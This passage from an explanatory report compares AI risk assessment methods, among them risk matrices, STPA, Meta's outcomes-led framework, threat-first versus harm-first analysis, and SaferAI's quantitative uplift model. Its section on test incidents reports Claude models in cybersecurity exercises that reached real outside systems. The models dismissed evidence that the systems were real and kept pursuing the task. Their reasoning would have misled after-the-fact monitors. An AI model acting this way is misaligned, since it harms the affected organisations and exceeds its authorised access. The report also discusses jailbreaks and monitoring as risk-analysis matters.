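| Probability | Catastrophic (1) | Critical (2) | Marginal (3) | Negligible (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (A): 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (B): 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (C): 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (D): 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
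| Improbable (E): under 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Each hazard gets a code made of a number and a letter, such as 2C, which Khlaaf calls the Hazard Risk Index. Khlaaf also widens the severity categories to include harms that a language model can cause. "Critical" now includes incitement, manipulation, radicalisation and discrimination that may injure people mentally or physically, as well as errors with serious consequences for many individuals.

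In Khlaaf's example, a language model produces text whose bias disproportionately harms or benefits some groups. Khlaaf rates the severity as Critical and the likelihood as Occasional, which gives 2C, a Serious risk in the military matrix. But Khlaaf's range for "Occasional" runs from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, so it also covers the military's "Probable" level, at which the same hazard would be High. The range also lacks a denominator. If it were measured per conversation, even a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 160 biased answers a year from the hospital's assistant, which is hard to reconcile with Khlaaf's description that the event "will occur several times".

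These ratings are only illustrations because Khlaaf leaves likelihood to later research, but assessors cannot rank hazards with the matrix without knowing likelihood. A Critical hazard can be High, Serious or Medium depending only on its likelihood letter. Khlaaf also wants assessors to recalculate the index after each round of safeguards and continue until no undesirable risk remains. Most safeguards for a biased model would make biased text rarer but no less harmful, so an assessor who cannot estimate likelihood cannot tell when to stop adding safeguards.

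For software, the Department of Defense combines severity with how much control the software has, from fully autonomous down to no effect on safety. It leaves out the probability that a software function will fail because it considers this "difficult at best" to determine and says that historical data cannot supply it. The resulting score determines how thoroughly engineers must analyse and test the software, and the department states that it does not measure risk. If engineers skip this work for the most critical functions, the programme has to record a High risk. The hospital's assistant would need stricter testing if it answered patients directly than if it drafted answers for a pharmacist to approve.

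### How a matrix can rank risks wrongly

Even with good estimates, a matrix can put risks in the wrong order. Under the military categories, a hazard that would cost $10 million and has a probability of 2 in a million is Catastrophic and Remote, which the matrix classes as Serious. A hazard that would cost $900,000 and has a probability of 9 in 1,000 is Marginal and Occasional, which the matrix classes as Medium. The second hazard is in the lower class, although its expected loss is $8,100, about 400 times the first hazard's $20.

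The matrix gives the same code to very different hazards. A hazard that could kill one person with a probability of 9 in 10,000 gets the same code as one that could kill a thousand people with the same probability, and as one that could kill one person with a probability of 2 in a million. One could argue, in the spirit of Kaplan and Garrick, that a rare disaster deserves more attention than its average harm suggests. This is reasonable, but it does not justify giving these hazards the same code.

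The rating also depends on how finely the assessor divides the hazards. Suppose confusion between drug names is a Critical hazard with a probability of 0.02 a year, which makes it a High risk. An assessor who instead lists 25 pairs of similar names, each with a probability of 0.0008, gets 25 Medium risks. The danger to patients is the same, but no single risk is now rated urgent enough to go to a director. The codes cannot be added, so the assessor would have to add the 25 probabilities to see that the total is still 0.02.

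### Harm with no broken part

A fault tree traces a harm back to failures, but harm can also arise when every part works as its designers intended. The engineer Nancy Leveson developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which helps analysts find harms of this kind. Khlaaf considers such techniques necessary for analysing behaviour that emerges when the parts of a complex system interact.

After naming the losses to prevent, the analyst draws who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back to the controller. For each control action, such as the pharmacist approving an answer, the analyst then considers four possibilities:

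- nobody takes the action when safety requires it;
- somebody takes it when it is unsafe;
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- it stops too soon or goes on too long.

Finally, the analyst works out how each of these could happen.

Suppose the hospital has set its chat software to release any answer after ten minutes, whether or not the pharmacist has checked it, so that patients are not left waiting. On a Sunday in flu season, questions arrive faster than one pharmacist can read them, and the software sends out answers with unchecked doses. The software is following its specification, the pharmacist is working at a safe speed, and the model makes no more errors than usual. The fault tree's figure of 0.01 for missed errors would not reflect this problem, because it covers only answers that the pharmacist has read. An analyst would find the problem by asking what happens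 if approval comes too late.

The hospital could then require the software to hold every answer about a dose until someone has checked it, and to show waiting patients a telephone number. STPA produces safety requirements like these but no probabilities, so the hospital would need another method to decide which requirement to pay for first.

### Meta's outcomes-led framework

In its Frontier AI Framework, Meta (2025) described an "outcomes-led approach" to assessing its most advanced models. It first identified catastrophic outcomes to prevent, then mapped the causal pathways that could produce them. Meta chose this approach because model capabilities keep changing, while the outcomes people want to prevent change less.

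Meta has since replaced that document with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which still describes an outcomes-led approach. Meta announced that it had added loss of control to the original subjects of cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Fortune (2026) reported on 8 April that Meta had evaluated a new model, Muse Spark, under the updated framework. In July 2026, Meta applied it to Muse Spark 1.1.

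One of the outcomes is the spread of known chemical or biological weapons of medium impact to people with low or moderate skill. Meta works back from this outcome to a scenario in which a small group gains the scientific ability to complete complex laboratory work. It then lists capabilities that would help the group, such as explaining technical material to non-experts, and tests whether its models have them. Most of the scenarios involve an adversary, so Meta uses threat modelling as a step within an outcome-based assessment.

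The 2025 version relied on AND-gate logic. Each scenario described an essential part of the path to a catastrophe, so if a model could not "uniquely enable" that part, Meta concluded that nobody could use the model to cause the catastrophe. This follows only if every path includes the part that Meta tested. If there is another path, the scenarios belong under an OR gate, and ruling out one of them proves much less. In the second version, Meta drops this argument and says it tries to simulate whole pathways.

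Meta also changed the criteria for its "critical" level and the response to it. In 2025 a model reached that level if it would uniquely enable a scenario and Meta could not reduce the risk, and the response was headed "Stop development". Now a model can reach it if continuing to develop the model could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, which is easier to meet. The response is now headed "Develop with Mitigations", and Meta may continue if it judges the catastrophic risks to be within acceptable levels.

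These outcomes are not yet measurable. The cyberattack entries refer to "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss" without specifying a number of deaths or a sum of money. In 2025 Meta acknowledged that the science of evaluation could not provide definitive figures for uplift, so senior staff made the final judgement with advice from experts.

### Harms missing from the list

The most serious weakness of outcome-based assessment is that it doesn't trace the causes of harms that nobody listed. The hospital can draw an excellent tree for dangerous doses and never consider the harm to patients who lose the telephone line and have no internet access. Within a tree, leaving out a cause under an OR gate makes the estimate too low, and leaving out a safeguard under an AND gate makes it too high.

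Meta acknowledges that there may be "unknown unknowns" among its threat scenarios, and it also deliberately excludes some known harms. To qualify, an outcome must be plausible, catastrophic, not achievable in the same way without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Gradual harms can fail the last test, and Meta leaves those to its other safety processes. The criteria keep the list of outcomes short enough to test, but a slow harm could grow very large without the framework covering it.

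Meta found that it could not list the harms from loss of control, because many may not be foreseeable. It starts instead from the failure of either of two safeguards, its ability to evaluate a model before deployment and its ability to monitor the model afterwards. It assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow if a system stopped performing as intended. In safety engineering, a failed safeguard is a hazard, so this part of Meta's outcomes-led framework starts from hazards.

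Jackson and colleagues describe another remedy, a method by Wisakanto and colleagues in which assessors trace paths forward from a system's capabilities and knowledge, and backward from the areas of life where it could do damage. The assessors consider what could happen both if the system is good at something and if it is bad at it, and they report the risk as a range instead of a single figure.

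The Reactor Safety Study gives some reason to think that a careful list can cover the important cases. Bartel records that Robert Budnitz, a member of the committee that reviewed the study, said forty years later that it had missed no important accident sequence. However, reactors have a fixed purpose and a known design, which made their accidents easier to list.

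## Which starting point finds which risks

The hospital's list of threats left out confusion between drug names because nobody intends it, and its fault tree for dangerous doses left out patients who lose their telephone line. Every starting point misses some risks, and assessors disagree about which omissions are worse.

### The case for starting with harms

Khlaaf argues from the distinction between safety engineering, which tries to stop a system from harming the world around it, and security engineering, which tries to protect the system from outside harm. Threat modelling is part of security engineering. Much of the harm that AI does involves no attacker, so an assessor who looks only for attackers will miss it.

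Threats are only one kind of hazard, so a safety assessment can include a threat model, but a threat model does not cover honest mistakes. Khlaaf still wants threat modelling included in the safety assessment, because an attacker who manipulates an AI model can use it to injure people.

Khlaaf also objects that AI developers have changed the meaning of "red teaming", a term they borrowed from security. In security, a red team stages an attack to find out whether an organisation notices and responds. AI developers use the term for probing a language model for harmful outputs, which Khlaaf would call stress testing. A company could do a lot of this testing without learning whether its staff would notice a real attack.

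Someone who prefers to start with threats can answer that the first argument depends on how threat modelling is defined. Touzet and colleagues say that it usually involves an adversary, but that NIST has also used the term for sources of harm without one. An assessor who followed that usage could list the confused drug names. This helps only if the assessor also asks different questions, because STRIDE's six questions are about what an intruder might do.

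A safety assessment can ignore attackers in practice even if its scope includes them in principle. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, give the example of American medical devices. Manufacturers already had to manage safety risks, yet the Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and Congress legislated on it in 2022. Qi and colleagues also found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times in a 2023 technical report on one of Meta's language models, though a word count is weaker evidence than the regulator's experience.

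### The case for starting with adversaries

Qi and colleagues want assessors to do both, and explain why adversaries need separate treatment. The risk of a known kind of accident is fairly stable, so enough past data gives a reasonable estimate, but attackers change their methods when a defence blocks them. A failure that happens by accident once in a million times may also happen every time if an attacker controls what triggers it. For example, someone who knew the wording that causes the hospital's once-in-six-years failure could produce it a hundred times in a morning.

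The two professions therefore solve different mathematical problems. Let *L*(*d*, *x*) be the loss when a system with design *d* receives input *x*. A safety engineer typically looks for the design with the smallest average loss over the inputs that people ordinarily send, and a security engineer for the design with the smallest worst-case loss over all the inputs that an attacker could choose:

Safety: minimise over *d* the average of *L*(*d*, *x*) for ordinary *x*

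Security: minimise over *d* the maximum of *L*(*d*, *x*) for any *x* an attacker can send

Suppose one version of the medicines assistant makes very few errors but recommends a fatal dose whenever a message contains a certain odd phrase. It could beat other versions on the first criterion but do much worse than them on the second.

Attackers also learn from failure. Touzet and colleagues point out that someone whose first 100 phishing messages fail will use what they learned to write the next one. An assessor who treats the attempts as independent, with a constant chance of success, will underestimate the risk that one eventually works.

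Another argument for starting with adversaries is that a list of harms doesn't identify what to defend. For example, knowing that a patient could take a dangerous dose doesn't tell you which password or server to protect. Starting with harms may also lead people to neglect weaknesses that do little damage today. Qi and colleagues give the example of jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards. Critics have argued that the bomb-making advice from jailbroken models was too naive to be dangerous. From a security perspective, the safeguard has failed however bad the advice is, and the failure will matter more as models improve. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, which strengthens this argument.

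The likelihood of a deliberate harm depends on who would want to cause it and whether they could. An assessor who starts from the harm may not consider these questions until late in the assessment, or may guess the answers.

Someone who prefers to start with harms can reply that a fault tree does lead to the password if the assessor keeps asking how the drug reference could be wrong. The harm is also the reason the drug reference deserves more protection than the canteen menu. The argument about likelihood applies only to deliberate harm, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that attackers adapt. If they adapt so quickly that past data is a poor guide, a forecast of who will attack next year is also weak. A worst-case analysis avoids this problem because it shows what a determined attacker could do to the hospital without estimating how likely such an attack is.

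Judging safeguards by the worst case can also lead people to discard useful ones. Qi and colleagues cite research in which a defence that attackers had already bypassed still made image classifiers more robust to ordinary distortions. Similarly, a filter on the hospital's assistant might fail against a clever attacker but still protect almost every patient.

An assessment of harms is also safer to publish than an assessment of threats, so outsiders can check it more easily. According to Qi and colleagues, the United States often found it easier to share nuclear safety techniques with other countries than nuclear security techniques, because sharing security techniques could expose its own weaknesses. Likewise, the hospital could publish its rate of missed urgent cases, but would be unwise to publish its list of ways to alter the drug reference.

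Harms seem the better place to start a list of risks, because they cover cases with and without an attacker. But if somebody might want a harm to happen, the assessor has to reassess it with an adversary in mind, because averages and independent probabilities can mislead in those cases.

### A benefits chatbot that fails one language group

Suppose a city puts a chatbot on its website to tell residents which benefits they can claim. It answers well in English, but in Vietnamese it confuses savings with income and tells some families that they earn too much, so they never apply. Nobody has attacked or misused the chatbot.

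An assessor who started from harms might list "an eligible family goes without a benefit after reading an answer" and then ask what could make the answer wrong. Khlaaf's list of protected characteristics includes language, so anyone working through it would have to consider whether the chatbot does worse in some languages. In a related example from Touzet and colleagues, an early hazard analysis of an AI system that allocates public services would identify biased training data as a possible cause of discrimination.

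With STRIDE, the assessor would ask whether somebody could pose as a caseworker, change the benefit rules or read residents' conversations. A benefits office should ask these questions, but the families could go on losing money even if nobody could do any of these things. Huwyler's taxonomy would do better because it includes biases and unreliable outputs.

Neither approach would reveal that the faulty language is Vietnamese, or how many families are affected. Families who believe they don't qualify have no reason to complain. The office would have to test the chatbot in every language, as the hospital did when it found the problem in Arabic. With twelve languages and five benefits, that means sixty sets of test questions, and somebody has to write new ones whenever the rules change.

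### Criminals who use AI for ransomware

Ransomware is software that locks an organisation's files until it pays. Both the adversary and the loss are obvious. A hospital that cannot open its records, for example, may have to turn patients away. AI misuse by criminals is also well documented. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, covers malicious activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It groups the activity into seven areas of harm, including cyber operations and fraud.

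Either approach would identify ransomware as a risk, but they tend to lead to different defences. An assessor who starts from the locked records asks how the hospital could lose access to them and soon concludes that it needs a good backup, which would also help after a fire or a failed software update. An assessor who starts from the criminals asks how they would get in and which steps AI would make easier. Murray and colleagues took the second approach and separated attacks on small companies from attacks on large ones.

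The backup shows why the hospital needs both. Suppose the chance that an attacker locks its records in a given year is 2%, and the backup happens to be unusable 1% of the time. If the two are independent, the chance of losing both is

0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002

or once in 5,000 years. But a criminal who wants to be paid has every reason to destroy the backup first. If half of the attackers manage this, the chance rises to about 0.01, or once in a century. The figures are invented, but the fifty-fold error comes from treating an intelligent opponent as bad luck.

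Neither approach shows how much of the danger comes from AI. Anthropic can describe the operations it detected on its own models, but not those it missed or those that used another company's model. An assessor would also need to know how many attacks would have happened without AI.

### Tests that reached the real internet

In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of outside organisations. The models were taking cybersecurity tests built by an external partner, and no outside attacker was involved. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected. As is standard in such tests, they ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released models.

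Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described the first three incidents, which the company then considered closer to operational failures. By September, it had concluded that the models' behaviour was also at fault. In their reasoning, the models tended to dismiss or misread evidence that the systems were real, and they kept pursuing the task when this could cause harm. This is Anthropic's account of its own models, and the company has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

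The incidents are hard to classify. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) assigns unintentional failures to safety and deliberate attacks to security, and argues that the distinction helps funders allocate money. By that rule the incidents belong to safety, although the affected organisations experienced break-ins. A risk like this could easily be left out of both the safety and the security budgets.

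A threat model of misuse would probably have missed this risk. Such a model starts with somebody who wants to do harm, and the people running these tests did not. Analysts who study hostile software assume it will try to get out, so they check its connections. A security review of the test environment that treated the AI model the same way might well have found the open connection. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended.

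An assessor who started from harms would have had to list "one of our tests damages an outside organisation", and few lists included anything like it. Meta's outcomes, for example, are catastrophes, and these incidents were much smaller. Methods that look for harm that can occur even when no part has failed come closer to identifying this risk. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) stresses that hazards can arise from events and interactions in the system around a model. In June 2026, before Anthropic's disclosures, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) used STPA to derive the requirement that the system must detect when a deployed model's abilities or autonomy exceed what the active safeguards can cover, and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. For a test without the usual safeguards, this would mean automatically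 checking that the isolation still works.

Probably neither approach would have predicted how the models behaved once they were connected. Anthropic had seen and published milder forms of both behaviours, but it says its testing before release "did not anticipate" these incidents. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and lacked an intended solution within its scope.

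Anthropic found the first three incidents, which comprised six test runs, by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Someone who read 1,000 of these at random would have had about a 96% chance of seeing none of the six. But when Anthropic later recreated a misconfigured exercise, the model from the most serious incident took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and two newer models did so roughly 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about the newer models' results because those models acted only after stating, correctly, that the setting was a simulation. Still, the results resemble Qi and colleagues' point about attackers, in that a failure can be very rare across all uses but common in one particular situation, in this case one created by a configuration error.

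### Tracing paths in both directions

Before the incidents, Anthropic knew about the behaviours, and anyone who runs such tests knows that networks can be misconfigured. But no scenario connected the two. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find such connections by tracing paths forward from the system's abilities, knowledge, tools and access, and backward from a harm.

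For the tests, the forward path starts with a model that is good at breaking into computers, continues through an exercise in which it is told to do so, and reaches an open connection. The backward path starts with a break-in at an outside organisation and works back to how a model could have got there. The connection may have been left open by mistake or opened on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident of the second kind at the UK's AI Security Institute, where testers had deliberately given a Claude model internet access and it took unauthorised actions. In a fault tree, the two kinds of connection belong under an OR gate, so fixing the configuration removes only the accidental one.

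Assessors can use each direction to check the other, adding any unlisted harm that a forward path leads to and any unlisted hazard that a backward path leads to. The benefits office could find its language problem from either direction, because "multilinguality" is one of the capabilities from which Wisakanto and colleagues trace paths. They also tell assessors to look for combinations of skill and incompetence, where a system carries out an unsafe plan very well. The test incidents fit this description closely, since the models were skilled at breaking in but poor at judging where they were.

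A bow-tie diagram combines both directions. Touzet and colleagues describe it as a fault tree and an event tree joined at a critical event, with safeguards marked on each side. Here the critical event would be a model acting on a computer outside its test. Isolation is a safeguard on the left, before the event, and monitoring is one on the right, after it. The diagram prompts analysts to ask whether one cause could defeat the safeguards on both sides. Anthropic found that new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run would have missed the most serious incident, because the reasoning persistently described the setting as a simulation. The mistake that let the model carry on would also have hidden the problem from the monitor. Anthropic's new monitors that block actions as they happen did reliably catch such behaviour.

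Organisations also need a joint approach after an incident, when they may not yet know whether an attack or a fault caused it. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a workshop report that covers both attacks on AI systems and harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

### What it costs to do both

The number of possible paths grows very quickly. Wisakanto and colleagues divide what an assessor might examine into ten broad groups, which make 45 pairs. The next level of detail has about 60 items, which make nearly 1,800 pairs and more than 34,000 sets of three. Each pair or set of three could produce several scenarios, and each scenario needs a reasoned estimate of severity and likelihood. Nobody can work through every combination, so for sets of three or more Wisakanto and colleagues recommend collecting known and imagined threats instead.

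They offer eleven versions of the procedure, from a quick look at the broad groups to a detailed analysis of how harms interact and spread. They warn that the work can still be "prohibitive" for urgent decisions and for organisations with few resources. It takes specialists from several fields, and the assessors may not have access to the details of a commercial model.

Wisakanto and colleagues also accept that assessors can rarely have both breadth and depth. They choose breadth, arguing that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often more useful than an excellent answer to the wrong one. This is sensible for a developer whose model has thousands of uses, but it suits the hospital less well, because it already knows most of its important questions and needs good answers about doses and urgent cases.

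An organisation with only a week could trace backward from its few worst harms, then forward from whatever has changed since the last assessment, such as a new tool or a new connection to the internet. It could set aside paths that a reliable safeguard blocks, if someone has checked that the safeguard is switched on.

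## Estimating a scenario in numbers

An organisation with a long list of scenarios has to decide which to deal with first. It helps to know how much harm each would cause in a year, and anyone deciding whether to release an AI model also needs to know how much of that harm the model would add. In December 2025 Murray and colleagues published a method for estimating both. They work at SaferAI, a non-profit organisation that specialises in managing AI risks, and their method has six steps:

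1. Choose a set of scenarios.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that somebody can estimate.
3. Estimate the baseline, which is the value of each quantity when attackers get no significant help from AI.
4. Pick key risk indicators, such as benchmark scores, as indirect evidence of how AI would change each quantity.
5. Estimate the uplift, which is the change from the baseline that AI assistance brings about.
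6. Combine the estimates into a figure for yearly harm.

The method is meant for risks from cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Murray and colleagues do not claim it works for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as labour market disruption. They first tried it on the nine cyberattack scenarios described earlier.

### The formula

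For a deliberate attack, the calculation is a single product:

expected yearly harm = actors × attempts per actor × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ) × damage per success

Each *p* is the probability that one step of the attack succeeds. The formula is a more detailed version of FAIR's, in which actors multiplied by attempts gives the number of threat events, and the product of the step probabilities gives the vulnerability. The extra detail is useful because AI can change each part separately. A model that writes code may enable attacks by criminals who could not program, while an automated tool may let existing gangs attack more often.

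Each step's probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. If 60% of attempts get into a hospital's network and half of those reach the patients' records, the second step's probability is 0.5, although only 30% of all attempts get that far.

Assessors have to judge how finely to divide an attack into steps. A specialist can estimate the chance of stealing a password more easily than the chance of a whole attack succeeding, and a narrow step is easier to match with a test of an AI model. But narrow steps commit the assessor to particular routes, so the calculation misses others, and two specialists may picture different attacks while answering the same question. Murray and colleagues include a step only if failing at it would stop the attack. They also try not to count the same obstacle twice, so if an attacker's skill at hiding already affects the chance of moving through a network,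 they don't give hiding a separate probability.

Attackers can complete some steps by more than one method. If a gang can get in by email with probability 0.4 or through a software flaw with probability 0.3, and it tries both, the OR gate from fault trees gives a 0.58 probability that at least one works, assuming the attempts are independent. Murray and colleagues add a "CHOICE" gate for cases where using one method rules out the other, perhaps because a second attempt would expose the attacker. The gang's probability of getting in is then at most 0.4.

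### A worked calculation

Suppose gangs attack hospitals in one country with ransomware. An attack succeeds if the gang gets into the network, reaches the servers that hold patient records, and locks both the records and their backups. All figures in this example are invented.

| Quantity | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 50 | 60 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per gang in a year | 4 | 5 | 1.25 |
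| Chance of getting in | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.17 |
| Chance of then reaching the servers | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Chance of then locking records and backups | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Damage per success | $2m | $2m | 1 |
| **Successful attacks in a year** | 24 | 50.4 | 2.1 |
| **Expected yearly harm** | $48m | $100.8m | 2.1 |

The baseline is 50 × 4 = 200 attempts, of which 12% (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4) succeed, giving 24 successes at $2m each. With AI, there are 300 attempts, and 16.8% succeed.

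AI therefore adds $52.8m a year. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) defines AI's contribution in the same way, as the harm with AI minus the baseline harm, and sums this difference over every route to harm that an assessor has modelled. A health ministry could add the $52.8m to similar figures for fraud and data theft, as long as no attack is counted in two scenarios.

The 2.1-fold rise has two sources. Attempts grew by a factor of 1.5 and the chance of success by a factor of 1.4, and 1.5 × 1.4 = 2.1. In dollars the split is less tidy. More attempts alone would add $24m and better odds alone would add $19.2m, which leaves $9.6m that arises only because the additional attempts also have the better odds. In their cyber study, Murray and colleagues deal with this by using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors, and applying them to logarithms.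 Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so nothing is left over:

ln 1.5 + ln 1.4 = ln 2.1

By this measure, more attempts account for 55% of the rise and better odds for 45%.

Defenders can see from the split what AI has changed, but they need not put their defences there. Since the formula is a product, halving any factor halves the harm. For example, AI had no effect on the gangs' chance of success at the last step, but if hospitals cut that chance from 0.4 to 0.2 by keeping copies of their records offline, the expected harm with AI would fall to $50.4m, almost back to the baseline.

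The calculation also assumes that every gang can use the AI model freely. The cyber study makes the same assumption, because people could still get past leading models' safeguards when Murray and colleagues wrote it. They suggest that a later version could include the chance that attackers get unrestricted access. That chance should multiply only the harm that AI adds. If safeguards prevented three-quarters of the added harm, the hospitals' total would be $48m + 0.25 × $52.8m = $61.2m. Multiplying the whole $100.8m by 0.25 would give $25.2m, which is too low because gangs without the model would still attack hospitals.

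### A baseline for real ransomware

For ransomware attacks on small companies, Murray and colleagues had to estimate how many gangs there are. They started from about 700 "affiliates", criminals who use ransomware supplied by larger groups. They assumed that about 200 of these were teams of roughly ten people, that 40% of the teams attacked companies of the right size, that 40% of those both stole and locked data, and that 29% of the remainder got in through flaws in software exposed to the internet. This left about ten teams. With about 200 attempts per team in a year, a success rate of 6.4% and damage of about $0.8m per success, the baseline is

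10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8m ≈ $102m a year

The success rate could be this low without any one step being very hard, since nine steps that each succeeded 74% of the time would give about the same figure. Recovery costs and lost business make up about four-fifths of the total damage, because Murray and colleagues assumed that only 30% of victims pay the ransom.

They checked the estimate against other evidence. The estimate implies that each gang member brings in about $210,000 a year in ransoms before costs, which they considered plausible. If every affiliate earned as much, ransoms worldwide would total about $600m a year, compared with a reported $813m in 2024. The two totals are reasonably close, given how rough the assumptions are. But these checks cover only the ransoms, which are about a fifth of the estimated harm, and the number of teams could plausibly be anywhere from one to forty.

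### From a benchmark score to a step in an attack

No records show how often gangs succeed with an unreleased model, so Murray and colleagues look for a key risk indicator for each quantity. For now they use benchmarks, which are inexpensive to run on every new model. They wanted benchmarks that models had not yet mastered, that other researchers trusted, and whose tasks resembled real attacks and could be ranked by difficulty. They considered two dozen and chose Cybench, which consists of 40 puzzles from hacking contests, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.

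Specialists then estimate each quantity for a hypothetical model that can solve every task up to a given difficulty. For the hospitals, they might estimate that a model limited to easy tasks would leave the chance of reaching the servers at 0.5, a better one would raise it to 0.6, and one that can solve the hardest tasks would raise it to 0.8. An assessor can then use a new model's benchmark results to look up an estimate, without questioning the specialists again.

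But real models do not always solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best BountyBench result that Murray and colleagues knew of came from an OpenAI system that had found five flaws, the 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st easiest of 47. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the researchers treated the system as able to find the fourteen easiest flaws. It had found only two of those, and the other three flaws it found were much harder.

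Some quantities had no suitable benchmark. Murray and colleagues used Cybench to estimate the success of extortion because its cryptography puzzles give some idea of how well an attacker could lock files. They acknowledge that neither of their two benchmarks is ideal for ransom negotiations, which depend more on the victim's finances and backups.

### Why ranges replace single values

Every number in the hospital calculation is uncertain, and a single total doesn't show how far off it might be. Murray and colleagues therefore give each quantity a lowest plausible, a most likely and a highest plausible value.

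The range matters even to someone who wants only an average. Suppose the most likely number of gangs without AI is 50, but it could be as low as 20 or as high as 200. For numbers of this kind, Murray and colleagues use a bell-like curve called a PERT distribution, which can lean to one side and has the mean

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6 = (20 + 200 + 200) ÷ 6 = 70

An assessor who put 50 into the formula would therefore underestimate the average number of gangs by more than a quarter.

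Ranges change the total even more. The hospital figures with AI are 300 attempts, a success rate of 0.168 and damage of $2m. Suppose the true value of each has a 50% chance of matching the figure, a 25% chance of being half as large and a 25% chance of being twice as large. If the three errors are independent, their 27 combinations produce only seven different totals.

| Expected yearly harm | Probability | Probability of at least this much |
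|---|---|---|
| $12.6m | 1.6% | 100% |
| $25.2m | 9.4% | 98.4% |
| $50.4m | 23.4% | 89.1% |
| $100.8m | 31.3% | 65.6% |
| $201.6m | 23.4% | 34.4% |
| $403.2m | 9.4% | 10.9% |
| $806.4m | 1.6% | 1.6% |

The assessor can now say there is a 34% chance of more than $200m a year. A ministry can compare this with a limit it has set in advance, which it could not do properly with the single figure of $100.8m. The probability-weighted average of the seven totals is $143.5m, which is higher than $100.8m because doubling a number adds more than halving it subtracts.

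Ten quantities that can each take thousands of values have too many combinations to list. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer instead draws a random value for each quantity from its range, multiplies the values together, records the result, and starts again. If 34,000 of 100,000 results exceed $200m, the estimated chance of exceeding $200m is 34%. In each round, Murray and colleagues draw all the values from one specialist's answers. A specialist who is pessimistic about one step may well be pessimistic about the rest, so mixing specialists' answers would cancel out some of that pessimism and make the range of results too narrow.

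In Murray and colleagues' method, the resulting percentage is easy to misread because it covers uncertainty about the average yearly harm but not variation from one year to the next. Suppose everyone agrees that an attack will succeed once in ten years on average and cost $1bn each time. The expected harm is then $100m a year with no uncertainty, so the simulation would give a zero chance of more than $200m a year, even though the loss would be $1bn in one year out of ten. Analysts can represent this variation by running a second simulation inside the first. Murray and colleagues mention this extension but left it out to keep their models simple.

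### What the cyber study estimated

Murray and colleagues estimated the harm from each of the nine scenarios at three levels of AI: none, the best available in autumn 2025, and a hypothetical model that could solve all the benchmark tasks they used. Nine human specialists estimated the uplift for ransomware against small companies. A language model made the estimates for all nine scenarios, answering in the roles of five different security specialists.

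With the AI of autumn 2025, the estimated harm was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose most for email fraud by amateurs, because the simulated specialists thought AI could already help write personalised messages and gather information about victims. The estimates were higher still with the hypothetical model. In the estimates, AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse.

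No single quantity drove the increases. The number of attacks grew most in email fraud and data theft. In data theft, the AI of 2025 did not improve the odds of success, so the rise there must have had another cause. The number of attempts per attacker was not the main cause of change in any scenario, partly because the simulated specialists expected more frequent attacks to attract police attention. Of the steps in an attack, AI helped most with getting in, running malicious code and doing the final damage, but this varied greatly between scenarios.

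The paired scenarios gave no clear sign that AI would help ransomware gangs move on to larger companies. The results for infrastructure sabotage were mixed. The estimated number of attackers grew more for large facilities, while the number of successful attacks grew more for small ones.

In two scenarios, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware against large companies, the estimated harm with the AI of 2025 fell below the baseline. One explanation is that the simulated specialists expected AI tools to hinder expert attackers and sometimes mislead them. The other is that they often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which can lower the mean even when the most likely number rises. Suppose the baseline is the earlier range of 20 to 200 gangs, with 50 most likely and a mean of 70. A simulated specialist might say that with AI the most likely number is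 60, in a range of 40 to 80, which gives a mean of 60. The two reductions are therefore weak evidence that AI makes anyone safer.

For ransomware against small companies, the simulated specialists' answers gave a range from $8.8m to $1.75bn a year with the AI of 2025. The simulation put the harm above the upper figure in one round out of twenty, and below the lower figure equally often. With the hypothetical model, the range was $30m to $2.9bn. (The baseline of $102m is a simple multiplication of best guesses, so it would be wrong to divide these figures by it to get the uplift.)

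The top of the range is hard to believe. At that end, ransoms alone from one narrow type of attack reach $374m a year, nearly half the reported worldwide total for 2024. Multiplying many wide ranges can produce extremes that no specialist would defend if asked about the total directly.

The human specialists expected much larger increases than the simulated specialists did, in some comparisons more than ten times as large. The two groups largely agreed about probabilities but not about quantities such as the number of gangs, for which the simulated answers were up to 70% lower. The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions and put more trust in comparisons, such as which defence to fund first.

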